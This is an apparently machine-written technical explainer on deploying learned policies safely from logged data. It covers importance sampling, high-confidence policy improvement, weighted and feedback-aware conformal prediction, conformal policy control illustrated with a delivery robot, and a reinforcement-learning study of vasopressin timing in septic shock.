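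Suppose the robot chose its speed separately on each of three legs of a trip. The candidate would drive fast on all three legs in 2.7% of trips. The cautious policy would do so once in a million trips, so the ratio is 27,000. A log of 1,000 trips would almost certainly contain no such trip, so the estimate would leave out any collisions that three fast legs would cause. If the log contained one and it ended in a collision, that trip alone would add 2,700 percentage points to the estimated risk. The estimate is correct on average over all possible logs, but an operator has only one log, and the estimate from it will probably understate this part of the risk.

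Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% but introduces some bias. It doesn't supply the missing information, because the single trip with a ratio of 27,000 would still have nearly all the weight.

### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate that depends on so few trips is a poor basis for deployment. Thomas and colleagues' procedure therefore tests a lower bound on performance instead of the estimate itself. It uses a fifth of the data to pick one candidate policy and the rest to test it. The search picks the policy with the best estimated performance among those likely to pass the test or, if none seems likely to pass, the one with the highest predicted lower bound. The old policy stays in place unless the lower bound from the test data, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$,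 reaches the minimum performance the user set.

In the strictest version of the test, $X_i$ is the reward of run $i$, scaled to lie between zero and one and multiplied by the run's weight. For $n$ test runs, the lower bound is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\min\{X_i,c\}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\,s_c^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the average after reducing every value above $c$ to $c$, which can only lower the average. The other terms subtract allowances for how large the values can be and how much they vary, where $s_c^2$ is the variance of the reduced values. A small $c$ discards much of the evidence from heavily weighted runs, but a large $c$ increases the allowances. The procedure sets aside 5% of the values to choose $c$.

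For the robot, the operator can use the violation-free score as the reward. Even with all 1,000 trips, δ at 5% and the most favorable $c$, the bound shows only that the candidate's risk is below about 46%. A Student's t-test on the same data gives about 24%, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is doubtful when ten trips have such large weights. The strict test bounds the cautious policy's own risk at 3.3%, so most of the looseness comes from the weights, not the size of the log.

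Thomas and colleagues tried the procedure on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill. No change passed the strict test with 50 runs, but improvements could pass with 900. Searching only among blends of the old policy and a new one reduced the number of runs needed to 400, because it kept the search from overfitting the small training set. A version that reruns the procedure as data arrive needed as few as 50 runs with the bootstrap test. On Mountain Car, the procedure wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the allowed error rate δ of 5%. It made no errors in a small grid world or in a simulation built from a large company's marketing data.

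The error probability δ applies to each use of the procedure. The original paper stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With δ at 5%, ten rounds allow up to a 50% chance of at least one mistake, and at 20 rounds the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. An operator who expects ten rounds and wants to keep the total chance of a mistake to 5% could set δ at 0.5%, but would need more data to pass each test.

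### Weighted conformal prediction

The methods so far estimate an average over many trips. An operator may also want to predict the outcome of a particular trip, such as how close the robot will come to an obstacle on a given route at a given speed. Conformal prediction turns any model's prediction into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability (a coverage guarantee). The ordinary version assumes that the new trip comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift.

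With δ as the permitted error, the most practical version works as follows:

1. Train a model $\mu$ on part of the log to predict the closest distance from the route and the speed, which together form the input $x$.
2. For each of the $n$ remaining trips, compute the size of the model's error, $V_i=|Y_i-\mu(X_i)|$.
3. Give each error a weight based on its likelihood ratio. The new trip's error is still unknown, so treat it as infinite and give it a weight too:

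$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{n+1}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)}.$$

4. Find the smallest threshold $q$ such that the errors no larger than $q$ have a total weight of at least $1-\delta$.
5. Predict that the closest distance will be within $q$ of $\mu(x)$.

Without the weights, the argument for coverage is that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors. The weights adjust those chances. Suppose the cautious policy and the candidate each made one trip, and we know that one trip was slow and the other fast, but not which policy made which. The probability that the cautious policy chose slow and the candidate chose fast is 0.90 × 0.30, or 0.27, and the probability of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002. So the fast trip is the candidate's with probability 0.27 / 0.272, or 99.3%, which is also its weight in the formula, 30 / (30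 + 0.22).

The prediction set becomes infinite when $p_{n+1}$ is greater than δ, because the recorded errors then have a total weight below $1-\delta$ and no finite threshold is high enough. If the operator uses 1,000 trips for calibration, a new fast trip has a weight of 30 / 1,030, or 2.9%. The set is then finite with a permitted error of 5% but infinite with 1%. The operator would need about 2,970 calibration trips to get a finite set at 1%. From an infinite set, the operator can at least see that the log can't support a prediction at that confidence level.

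A finite set guarantees less than it may seem to, because the guarantee is an average over trips. The candidate drives fast on 30% of trips, so with a permitted error of 10%, the sets could be wrong on a third of the fast trips if they were right on all the slow and medium ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise. In each of 5,000 trials, they chose test inputs that differed systematically from the calibration inputs and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the test outcomes, while the weighted version covered 90.8%. The weighted version's coverage varied more from trial to trial, and its smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

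### Estimated ratios

When a record lacks the action probabilities, the weighted method needs good estimates of the likelihood ratios, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of coming from the test set, the estimated ratio is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. With these estimates, coverage averaged 91.0%.

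This was a favorable test because there were only five input variables and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right mathematical form for the shift the researchers had created. The other, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly one in about 2% of cases. That makes the ratio infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

That limit caps the estimated odds at 99. It prevents numerical problems, but it can hide a lack of overlap. If the log contains nothing like the new input, the correct prediction set is infinite, but the capped ratio may produce a finite set that looks like any other. An operator who caps ratios should record which inputs reached the cap and treat their predictions as unsupported.

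### When the log has shaped the candidate

Standard covariate shift assumes that someone chose the candidate without looking at the data used to evaluate it. But operators often train the candidate on the cautious policy's log. If a risky shortcut happened to go well on its few logged trips, training makes the candidate favor it, and the same lucky trips then make the candidate look good. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and describe it in three steps:

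1. The learner collects data from a starting distribution.
2. The data determine a new distribution of inputs, for example by training a model that proposes them.
3. The next input comes from that new distribution, while the rule that links inputs to outcomes stays the same.

The simplest remedy is to split the data, as in high-confidence policy improvement. If the operator trains the candidate on one part and calibrates on the other, the candidate does not depend on the calibration data, so the standard weights apply again. But each part is smaller, which matters most when the log has only ten fast trips.

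Fannjiang and colleagues also derived weights that let the same data serve both purposes. For each logged point $Z_i$, their method asks what would have happened if that point had been the new one and the new one had been in the log. The operator removes $Z_i$, adds the new input $x$ with a possible outcome $y$, and works out which distribution the training procedure would then have produced. The weight is proportional to

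$$\frac{\tilde p_{\,Z_{-i}\cup\{(x,y)\}}(X_i)}{p(X_i)},$$

where $\tilde p$ is that hypothetical distribution and $p$ is the original one. In general, this means training a model for every combination of a data point and a possible outcome. For some simple models, such as ridge regression, $n+1$ models are enough.

The researchers tested the method on protein design, where a model learns from measured proteins and then proposes better ones. They trained on 96 to 384 proteins from a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins with known brightness, and varied how strongly the procedure favored high predicted brightness. The target coverage for the prediction sets was 90%, and actual coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the sets were about as small as they could be. However, with 96 training proteins and a stronger preference for high predicted brightness, many sets contained the entire range of possible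 brightness, so the predictions were useless even though the guarantee still held.

Standard weights, which ignore the feedback, usually gave wider sets than necessary in these experiments. Erring in that direction was harmless, but no theorem guarantees that the error will go the same way elsewhere. The methods differed less with more training data and with less aggressive proposals, because each data point then had less influence on what the procedure proposed.

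In another experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues designed proteins for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with 10,000 proteins for calibration. The average quality of the proposed proteins rose with each bolder setting. Almost none of the prediction sets were infinite at the four mildest settings, but more than 17% were at the boldest. The researchers suggest choosing a setting just before or soon after the uncertainty starts to climb. The robot's operator could similarly count how many of the candidate's proposed trips get an infinite set before allowing any of them.

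### Many rounds of feedback

If the operator deploys the candidate, logs its trips and trains another policy on the larger log, each policy depends on everything that came before it. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the method to this case. They generalized the argument about forgetting which of two trips came first. With $n$ initial points and $t$ later ones, the weight of point $i$ is the share of probability that belongs to orderings in which it comes last:

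$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+t)=i}\ \prod_j p\big(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)}{\sum_{\sigma}\ \prod_j p\big(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)}.$$

Here σ runs over all possible orderings, and each factor is the probability that a policy trained on the earlier points would have chosen the next input. The coverage guarantee is exact if the operator can compute these weights. After 1,000 initial trips and five later ones, the computation takes about 10¹⁵ evaluations. The researchers therefore approximate the weights using only the most recent $d$ steps. With $d=2$, this takes about a million evaluations, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

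In their protein experiments, the approximation kept coverage at or above the target where both ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method fell below it. With a neural network and $d$ at 3 or 4, coverage stayed at or above the target for all ten rounds. In a separate task, where a learner repeatedly chose the data it was most uncertain about, coverage held for 70 steps. Some prediction intervals in the protein experiments were infinite, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy had moved too aggressively.

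A conformal guarantee also averages over the logs that an operator might have collected. An unlucky log can lead to a policy whose risk is above the limit, even if the average risk over all logs is below it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to keep the probability of exceeding the risk limit α below δ in every round.

They also replace the sum over orderings with a faster approximation. They make a table with a row for each round's policy, a column for each action taken so far, and a final column for a simulated next action. Each cell contains the probability that the policy would take that action. An algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to one, because every action must have exactly one place in the sequence. The last row gives the approximate weights for the next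 policy.

If all the data came from a single cautious policy, the exact weights reduce to ordinary likelihood ratios divided by their total. The method also assumes the worst possible loss for the simulated next action. For the robot, this raises the estimated risk from 7.9% to 10.6% if that action is a fast trip.

Guo and colleagues proved that their estimate's variance has an upper bound no larger than the one for ordinary importance weighting, although the variance itself may not always be smaller. They then add a margin for error that covers every candidate at once, because choosing by estimated risk favors candidates whose risk is underestimated. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only as the number of rounds grows without limit and is least certain in the first few rounds, when the operator has the least evidence about the new behavior.

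### A treatment rule that acts sooner than doctors

Researchers have applied these methods to records of doctors' decisions in intensive care. Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors first give norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin, but the best time to add it is uncertain. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* says that guidelines recommend adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

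*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends starting vasopressin or waiting. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ failure and lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues. The researchers evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

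| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours from the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |

The rule was bolder mainly in how many patients it would treat and at what dose. Its timing differed little from the doctors', and in one of the three outside datasets it started the drug later than they did, at a median of five hours instead of four.

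The rule's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 points on the study's reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 California patients, the estimated advantage was 15 points, but the interval of −48 to 129 was too wide to show whether the rule was better or worse. In a separate analysis of the outside hospitals, the odds of death were 19% lower when the doctors' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

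The rule's timing had limited overlap with the doctors'. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also gave it, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended. Long stays also make the weights unstable, since a ratio of 1.1 per hour compounds to about 93,000 over 120 hours. In addition, researchers must estimate the doctors' probabilities from patient charts.

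A more basic problem is that the charts are incomplete. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. They also acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could help patients in other ways.

Suppose vasopressin timing has no effect, and half of the patients are in closely monitored units. In those units, 30% of patients die and 60% start the drug early. In the other units, 50% die and 30% start early. If the record omits each patient's unit, it shows only that 37% of early starters die, compared with 43% of the rest. The odds ratio is 0.78, slightly more favorable than the study's, even though timing has no effect. More patients would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove the error.

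The researchers calculated that such a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by a factor of about 1.46. They also ran checks in which they expected no association, and found none. However, the interval for one of these checks ran from 0.94 to 1.44, so that check could have missed a bias as large as the reported benefit.

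Other choices in the analysis affected the result. Adjusting for differences between hospitals and intensive care units in one dataset gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods or weighted every part of the reward equally. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on interpreting such studies, compares the finding with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together show a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials tested whether to give the drug, not when, but the guide still advises caution because the study's benefit is so large. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better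 than clinicians at these decisions.

A randomized trial can address the hidden factors, because the assignment doesn't depend on how ill a patient is or how closely anyone is watching. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes one at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates monthly between recommending that doctors start vasopressin when other blood-pressure drugs reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and recommending that they wait until 0.4. The researchers planned to enroll about 2,050 patients by the end of July 2025, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. The trial compares only these two dose thresholds and doesn't test the learned rule, which also uses organ failure, lactate and the time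 since shock began.

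## Setting how far the new policy may depart from the cautious one

With an estimated risk of 7.9%, the robot's candidate policy is too dangerous for an operator whose tolerance is 3%. But the operator could choose one of the many policies between the candidate and the cautious policy, and the boldest one with an acceptable risk would bring the most extra deliveries. The difficulty is that the operator has to use the same log both to find that policy and to show that it is safe.

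### Why the chosen policy's estimate is too low

Suppose the operator has 20 candidates, each with a true risk of 4%, and the risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each candidate has a 16% chance of an estimate below 3%, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 looks safe. The lowest estimate averages about 2.1%. Each estimate is correct on average, but the operator picks a candidate because its estimate is low, and a low estimate here is due only to chance. Estimates from a shared log have correlated errors, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

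Prinster and colleagues relate this to the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. The effect grows over several rounds of training because each round moves the policy further from the data, where the estimates contain more error to exploit.

High-confidence policy improvement avoids the problem by testing a single candidate on fresh data, but if that candidate fails, the old policy stays in place. Other methods keep the new policy near the old one with a penalty or a divergence budget. An operator can say how many collisions are tolerable, but usually doesn't know how many nats of KL divergence that corresponds to. To find out, the operator would have to deploy policies with several budgets and count the collisions.

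Prinster and colleagues propose conformal policy control, which builds on an older method, conformal risk control. It takes the tolerated risk as input and uses the cautious policy's data to calculate how far the new policy may depart from the cautious one.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a single setting λ, where a higher λ is more cautious. In a program that flags scans for a doctor, for example, λ could be how readily it flags them. Each of $n$ calibration cases has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and $B$. The method picks the lowest λ that satisfies

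$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha.$$

The $B$ stands in for the unknown loss on the next case. If the order of the cases carries no information, the expected loss on that case is at most α.

The proof compares the real method with a hypothetical one that uses the next case's actual loss in place of $B$, the worst possible loss. The hypothetical method picks a setting that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ cases at or below α. The next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. Because the real method assumes the worst loss, it picks a setting at least as cautious. If more caution never increases a loss, the real method's expected loss is at most α too.

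Under many loss functions, more caution can increase the loss. Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question with ten claims, and the only false one is among the two it is most confident about. If a filter keeps all ten claims, 10% of them are false, but a stricter filter that keeps only the top two raises that to 50%.

Prinster and colleagues therefore search from the most cautious setting toward bolder ones and stop at the first failure, so every setting more cautious than the chosen one has also passed. This isn't enough for a guarantee. They construct an example with three cases and four settings in which the expected loss is 1.5α, because the search always stops exactly where the left-out case has its highest loss. Their theorem adds a term for such instability:

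$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha+K\varepsilon.$$

Here $K$ limits how fast a loss can change with λ, and ε measures how far the chosen setting $\hat\lambda$ moves, on average, when one case replaces another. An operator who knows $K$ can set a stricter target so that the final guarantee is α.

### Clipping the candidate

The robot's collisions have no such setting. A fast trip on a given route ends in a collision or it doesn't, and the operator can change only how often fast trips occur. Conformal policy control therefore puts the setting on the policy:

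$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\{\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

The symbol ∝ means that the operator rescales the results to add up to one. When β is very small, the second term is smaller for every action, and rescaling gives back the cautious policy. When β is very large, the result is the candidate. Values in between limit the actions that the candidate favors most strongly compared with the cautious policy.

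Because of the rescaling, the largest likelihood ratio can exceed β. For the robot at β = 1.3, medium and fast trips become 3.9 times as likely as under the cautious policy.

The method can make an action more likely only if the cautious policy already takes it some of the time. Any other action has probability zero at every β. If the cautious policy is a deterministic rule, such as a dosing protocol, clipping therefore always returns the same rule.

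To choose β, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. Split the log, use one part to train the candidate, and keep the other for calibration.
2. Start with the smallest β on a list, which reproduces the cautious policy.
3. Weight each calibration trip by $w_i=\pi_\beta/\pi_0$, and find $w_{\max}$, the largest weight the next action could have.
4. Calculate the adjusted risk, which assumes the worst loss for the next trip:

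$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}.$$

5. If the adjusted risk is at most α, move to the next β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed. If even the smallest β failed, keep the cautious policy.

The operator must stop at the first setting that fails, even though a bolder one might pass. The bolder setting may actually be safer, for instance if medium speed is dangerous in traffic and high speed isn't. But its estimated risk may also be lower by chance, and searching past a failure for a setting that passes would bring back the selection problem.

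### The robot with a tolerance of 3%

Suppose the operator trained the candidate on other data, so all 1,000 logged trips are available for calibration. A collision counts as a loss of one.

| β | Slow / medium / fast | Adjusted risk | Average of the hourly delivery figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% / 18% / 2% | 2.0% | 10.9 |
| 1 | 67% / 30% / 3% | 2.7% | 11.5 |
| 1.3 | 61% / 35% / 4% | 2.96% | 11.7 |
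| 1.5 | 57% / 39% / 4% | 3.1% | 11.9 |
| 2 | 50% / 45% / 5% | 3.5% | 12.2 |

At β = 1.3, the clipped values are 0.2 for slow trips, 0.117 for medium and 0.013 for fast. Dividing each by their sum, 0.33, gives the policy in the table. The logged collisions have a total weight of 25.8, and the imagined collision on the next trip adds 3.9. Dividing 29.7 by the total weight of 1,003.9 gives an adjusted risk of 2.96%, just within the 3% tolerance. At β = 1.5, the adjusted risk is above 3%, so the search stops and the operator uses 1.3.

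The chosen policy raises the average delivery figure from 10.4 to 11.7, about a third of the gain that the full candidate offers. A ratio cap based only on the cautious policy's total risk would have been stricter. With a tolerance of 3% and a logged risk of 1.4%, no action could become more than 2.1 times as likely as under the cautious policy, and the best policy within that cap gets about an eighth of the full candidate's gain. The cap must hold even if every collision happened on the kinds of trips that the new policy makes more common. Calibration allows a larger change because it uses the speed recorded with each collision, and 9 of the 14 collisions happened on slow trips, which the new policy makes rarer.

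The allowance for the next trip is small here because the log contains many trips. With 100 trips and the same collision rates, the adjusted risk at β = 1.3 would be 6.3%.

### What the theorem guarantees

If $\hat\beta$ is the chosen setting, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next action satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

The stability term ε is the expected relative change in $\hat\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. It accounts for the remaining selection effect. If a single trip can change the choice of policy, the operator may be choosing a bold policy because of luck.

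For the robot, every 1% of average change adds nearly one percentage point to the guaranteed limit, so even an average change of 2% would raise it from 3% to about 4.9%. A few trips strongly affect the choice. With a finely spaced list of values, the search would stop at about 1.35. If one of the two collisions on fast trips had not happened, it would have continued to about 2.0, and with one more collision it would have stopped at about 1.0. Most trips hardly affect the choice, so the average change is far smaller than in these examples. The operator can roughly estimate ε by removing trips one at a time and repeating the search.

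The theorem assumes that the cautious policy's true risk is at most α, that losses lie between 0 and $B$, and that all the policies give some probability to the same actions. It also assumes that the operator can calculate the weights exactly and that the smallest β passes the test, which the operator can check directly. The robot's cautious policy has an adjusted risk of 1.5%, so it passes with a limit of 3% but would fail with a limit of 1.4%, its logged risk.

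Only the policy has to change smoothly with the setting; the loss does not. Clipping ensures this, since doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action. In the general version of conformal risk control, by contrast, $K$ depends on how the world responds to the setting, which the operator may not know.

### Drawing actions from the clipped policy

With three speeds, the operator can write the new policy in a table. A program that designs proteins chooses among far too many sequences to add up all the clipped values. Prinster and colleagues use rejection sampling, which doesn't require that sum. The program draws an action from the candidate and accepts it with probability

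$$\min\{1,\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)/\pi_1(a\mid x)\}.$$

If the robot rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1.3, it accepts every slow draw, 23% of medium draws and 4% of fast ones, so it needs about three draws per trip. It carries out only the accepted action, so the rejected ones use only computing time.

When β is small, drawing from the cautious policy and accepting with probability $\min\{1,\pi_1/(\beta\pi_0)\}$ usually wastes fewer draws. Either way, the operator can change the tolerance later by changing only β, without retraining the candidate.

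### Experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested the general version of conformal risk control on a filter for medical answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered questions from four collections, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had labeled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it. The filter kept claims above a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. That share can rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

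The researchers tried 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, each on 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims was at or below the tolerance in all 20 cases. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative tests each threshold with a high-probability bound. The other replaces each answer's loss with the worst loss at any stricter threshold, far more pessimistic than necessary. The experiment tests the calibration more than the truth of the answers, because it had no new policy and a language model decided what counted as false.

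The other experiments tested policy control itself. In active learning, a program chooses which data to learn from, and here it was more likely to choose records when its predictions for them were uncertain. The data concerned robot arm movements, airfoil noise and medical expenses. The researchers labeled unusual records as likely to be infeasible and set the tolerance for infeasible choices at 20%. Policy control kept the rate of these choices at that level while prediction errors fell, sometimes below what they were without control.

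The program started with only 48 records and used about ten of them for calibration. With ten records, the allowance for the next case alone is at least one-eleventh, or 9%, so the experiment could not have started with a tolerance of 5%. Infeasible choices also did little harm because their measurements were only slightly noisier.

The hardest task was an artificial version of protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which were scored for including certain patterns. Sequences containing forbidden pairs of neighboring symbols were infeasible. The cautious policy was trained on about 100,000 sequences produced by a simpler search, and the researchers then improved it over 20 rounds of preference training. They chose a training method known to produce many infeasible sequences. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control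 kept the infeasible share near the chosen tolerance while scores rose. With tolerances above 0.6, the controlled policies did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences.

In a fourth experiment, a program searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional function with hidden infeasible regions. The tolerated violation rate was 40%. Standard constrained optimization exceeded this rate at all three levels of sampling randomness. Policy control kept violations well below 40%, with similar or better rewards.

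### From wasted tests to real harm

These results show that the benefits of control can outweigh its drawbacks when a violation wastes a test. They are weaker evidence about violations that hurt someone. A tolerance of 60% allows six infeasible sequences in ten, which may be fine in a laboratory, but the same tolerance would be absurd for collisions. Even the robot's 3% means one collision in about 33 trips.

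Much lower tolerances require much more data. Suppose the operator will accept one collision in 10,000 trips. Because of the allowance for the next trip, the cautious policy needs 9,999 calibration trips to pass even if the log contains no collisions. A policy that makes some action four times as likely needs nearly 40,000. Each collision in the log raises these numbers. For rare and severe harms, the method will often return the cautious policy, which is the right result when the log is too short to support a bolder one.

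### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee covers average risk, so a policy with a 3% risk overall can be much more dangerous on a few routes. The operator could set a separate tolerance for those routes, but each calibration would then be based on fewer trips.

The weights are exact for the robot because a single known policy produced the whole log. But after several rounds, computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the data, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past data as random draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate $w_{\max}$ from a sample of proposed actions, which can miss a rare action with a larger weight. The experiments used both approximations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

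The situations the robot faces must also stay the same, so the operator has to recalibrate if it moves to busier streets. The method needs the exact probability of each action under both policies. If the cautious policy is a person, the operator can only estimate that person's probabilities.

### A guarantee for most logs

An unlucky log can still lead to a policy whose risk is above α, and the method of Guo and colleagues aims to keep the probability of this below δ. It starts from the approximate weights described earlier. If $J$ is the table of probabilities that each round's policy gives to each action, the weights come from the closest table in which every row and column adds up to one:

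$$Q^\star=\arg\min_Q\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,J).$$

The rescaling procedure that finds this table is called the Sinkhorn algorithm. The approximation is poor with very little data but improves quickly with more. In the earlier example with one slow and one fast trip, the fast trip's Sinkhorn weight is 92.1%, compared with an exact 99.3%. With the robot's 1,000 trips and a simulated fast trip, each fast trip's Sinkhorn weight under the candidate is 2.86%, compared with an exact 2.91%. Both errors give the risky trips too little weight.

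The method then adds a safety margin with a bootstrap. The usual bootstrap resamples the data, but that would disturb the order in which each policy learned from earlier results. Guo and colleagues leave the data in place and multiply each case's contribution to the error by a random number $\zeta_i$ from a standard normal distribution. For each set of random numbers, they record the largest total error among all the policies under consideration:

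$$T^*=\max_\lambda\ \sum_i \zeta_i\,p_i(\lambda)\,\big(L_i-\hat\ell(\lambda)\big).$$

Here λ identifies a policy, $p_i(\lambda)$ is the weight of case $i$, and $\hat\ell(\lambda)$ is the estimated risk. The margin is the value that $T^*$ exceeds in a fraction δ of many repetitions. A policy is eligible if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. The operator can pick any eligible policy because the margin covers the largest estimation error across the whole set of policies. If no policy is eligible, the method uses a fallback whose risk the operator already accepts.

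This protection removes the robot's gain. If the set is the five values of β in the table, δ is 10%, and the simulated next trip is fast, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. Even β = 0.5 then has an upper limit of about 3.5%, so the robot keeps its cautious policy. If the operator had considered only β = 0.5, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and that policy would pass with an upper limit of 2.7%. Every policy gets the same margin, which depends largely on the policy with the noisiest estimate. A short list of modest policies is therefore more likely to produce one that passes than a long list that includes bold ones. The operator has to settle the list before seeing the results, because dropping the bold policies afterwards would be another form of selection.

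Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with changing policies:

| Task | Risk | α | δ | Cases at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 4% | 10% | 50 |
| Stock selection | Chance of picking the worst stock | 10% | 10% | 300 |
| Safety questions | Error rate among answered questions | 10% | 20% | 512 |

The high-probability method had the lowest risk on all three tasks, and its risk stayed within the tolerance at least as often as δ required. On the breast cancer task, a version that controls only the average risk kept it below 4% from the beginning, while the competing methods needed more data to do so. Its risk estimates also had less bias and variance than ordinary importance weighting. The safety question task used a fixed sequence of models, so only the other two tasks tested feedback from earlier data.

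The difference between the two kinds of guarantee was clearest on medical answers, where Guo and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 random splits. The general version of conformal risk control kept more true claims but exceeded the tolerance on too many splits for a high-probability guarantee. The new method met its target of staying within the tolerance on at least 80% of splits. A method based on stricter statistical bounds did too, but discarded many more true claims.

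The theorem for the new method holds only asymptotically, and it assumes a fixed, finite set of policies that each give every action at least some minimum probability. The method also approximates the weights by keeping the learned policies fixed and reordering only the cases. Exact weights would require working out which policy the training would have produced for every possible order of the data. A finite-sample test, such as the one in high-confidence policy improvement, would give an operator a firmer guarantee for the first deployment, though that test is often too strict for a short log.

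### Switching only where it reduces risk most

Clipping applies the same limit everywhere, although the candidate policy may be dangerous in only a few situations. Suppose 1% of trips are near schools, where the candidate's collision risk is ten percentage points higher than the cautious policy's, and the rest are on empty roads, where it is only 0.1 points higher. Using the cautious policy only near schools would then reduce the total risk about as much as using it on all the other trips.

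Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, develop this idea for deterministic policies, which clipping can't adjust. They start with a policy that people want to keep and change as few of its decisions as possible while bringing its risk within a budget. For each situation $x$, a score measures how much risk a change would remove:

$$\Delta(x)=g(\pi(x),x)-\min_a g(a,x).$$

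Here $g(a,x)$ is the chance of a violation after action $a$, and $\pi(x)$ is the existing policy's action. If these chances are known, the best solution is to switch wherever the score exceeds a threshold. In practice, a model estimates the scores, and the method uses calibration data to find the highest threshold at which the number of violations plus one, divided by $n+1$, is within the budget.

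If the fallback never causes a violation, switching to it more often can't increase the risk, and the expected risk is at most the budget. Without such a fallback, the risk can exceed the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$. This weaker result requires that the fallback's own risk is within the budget and that higher scores reliably indicate a benefit from switching.

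In one experiment, an image classifier classified chest X-rays, and a policy chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more tests. Each combination of action and diagnosis had a loss from 0 to 10. When only losses of 7 or more counted as violations, ordering more tests was always safe. The original policy had a risk of 4%, and Joshi and colleagues reduced it to 2% by changing 6% of the decisions. This raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63, while ordering tests for everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

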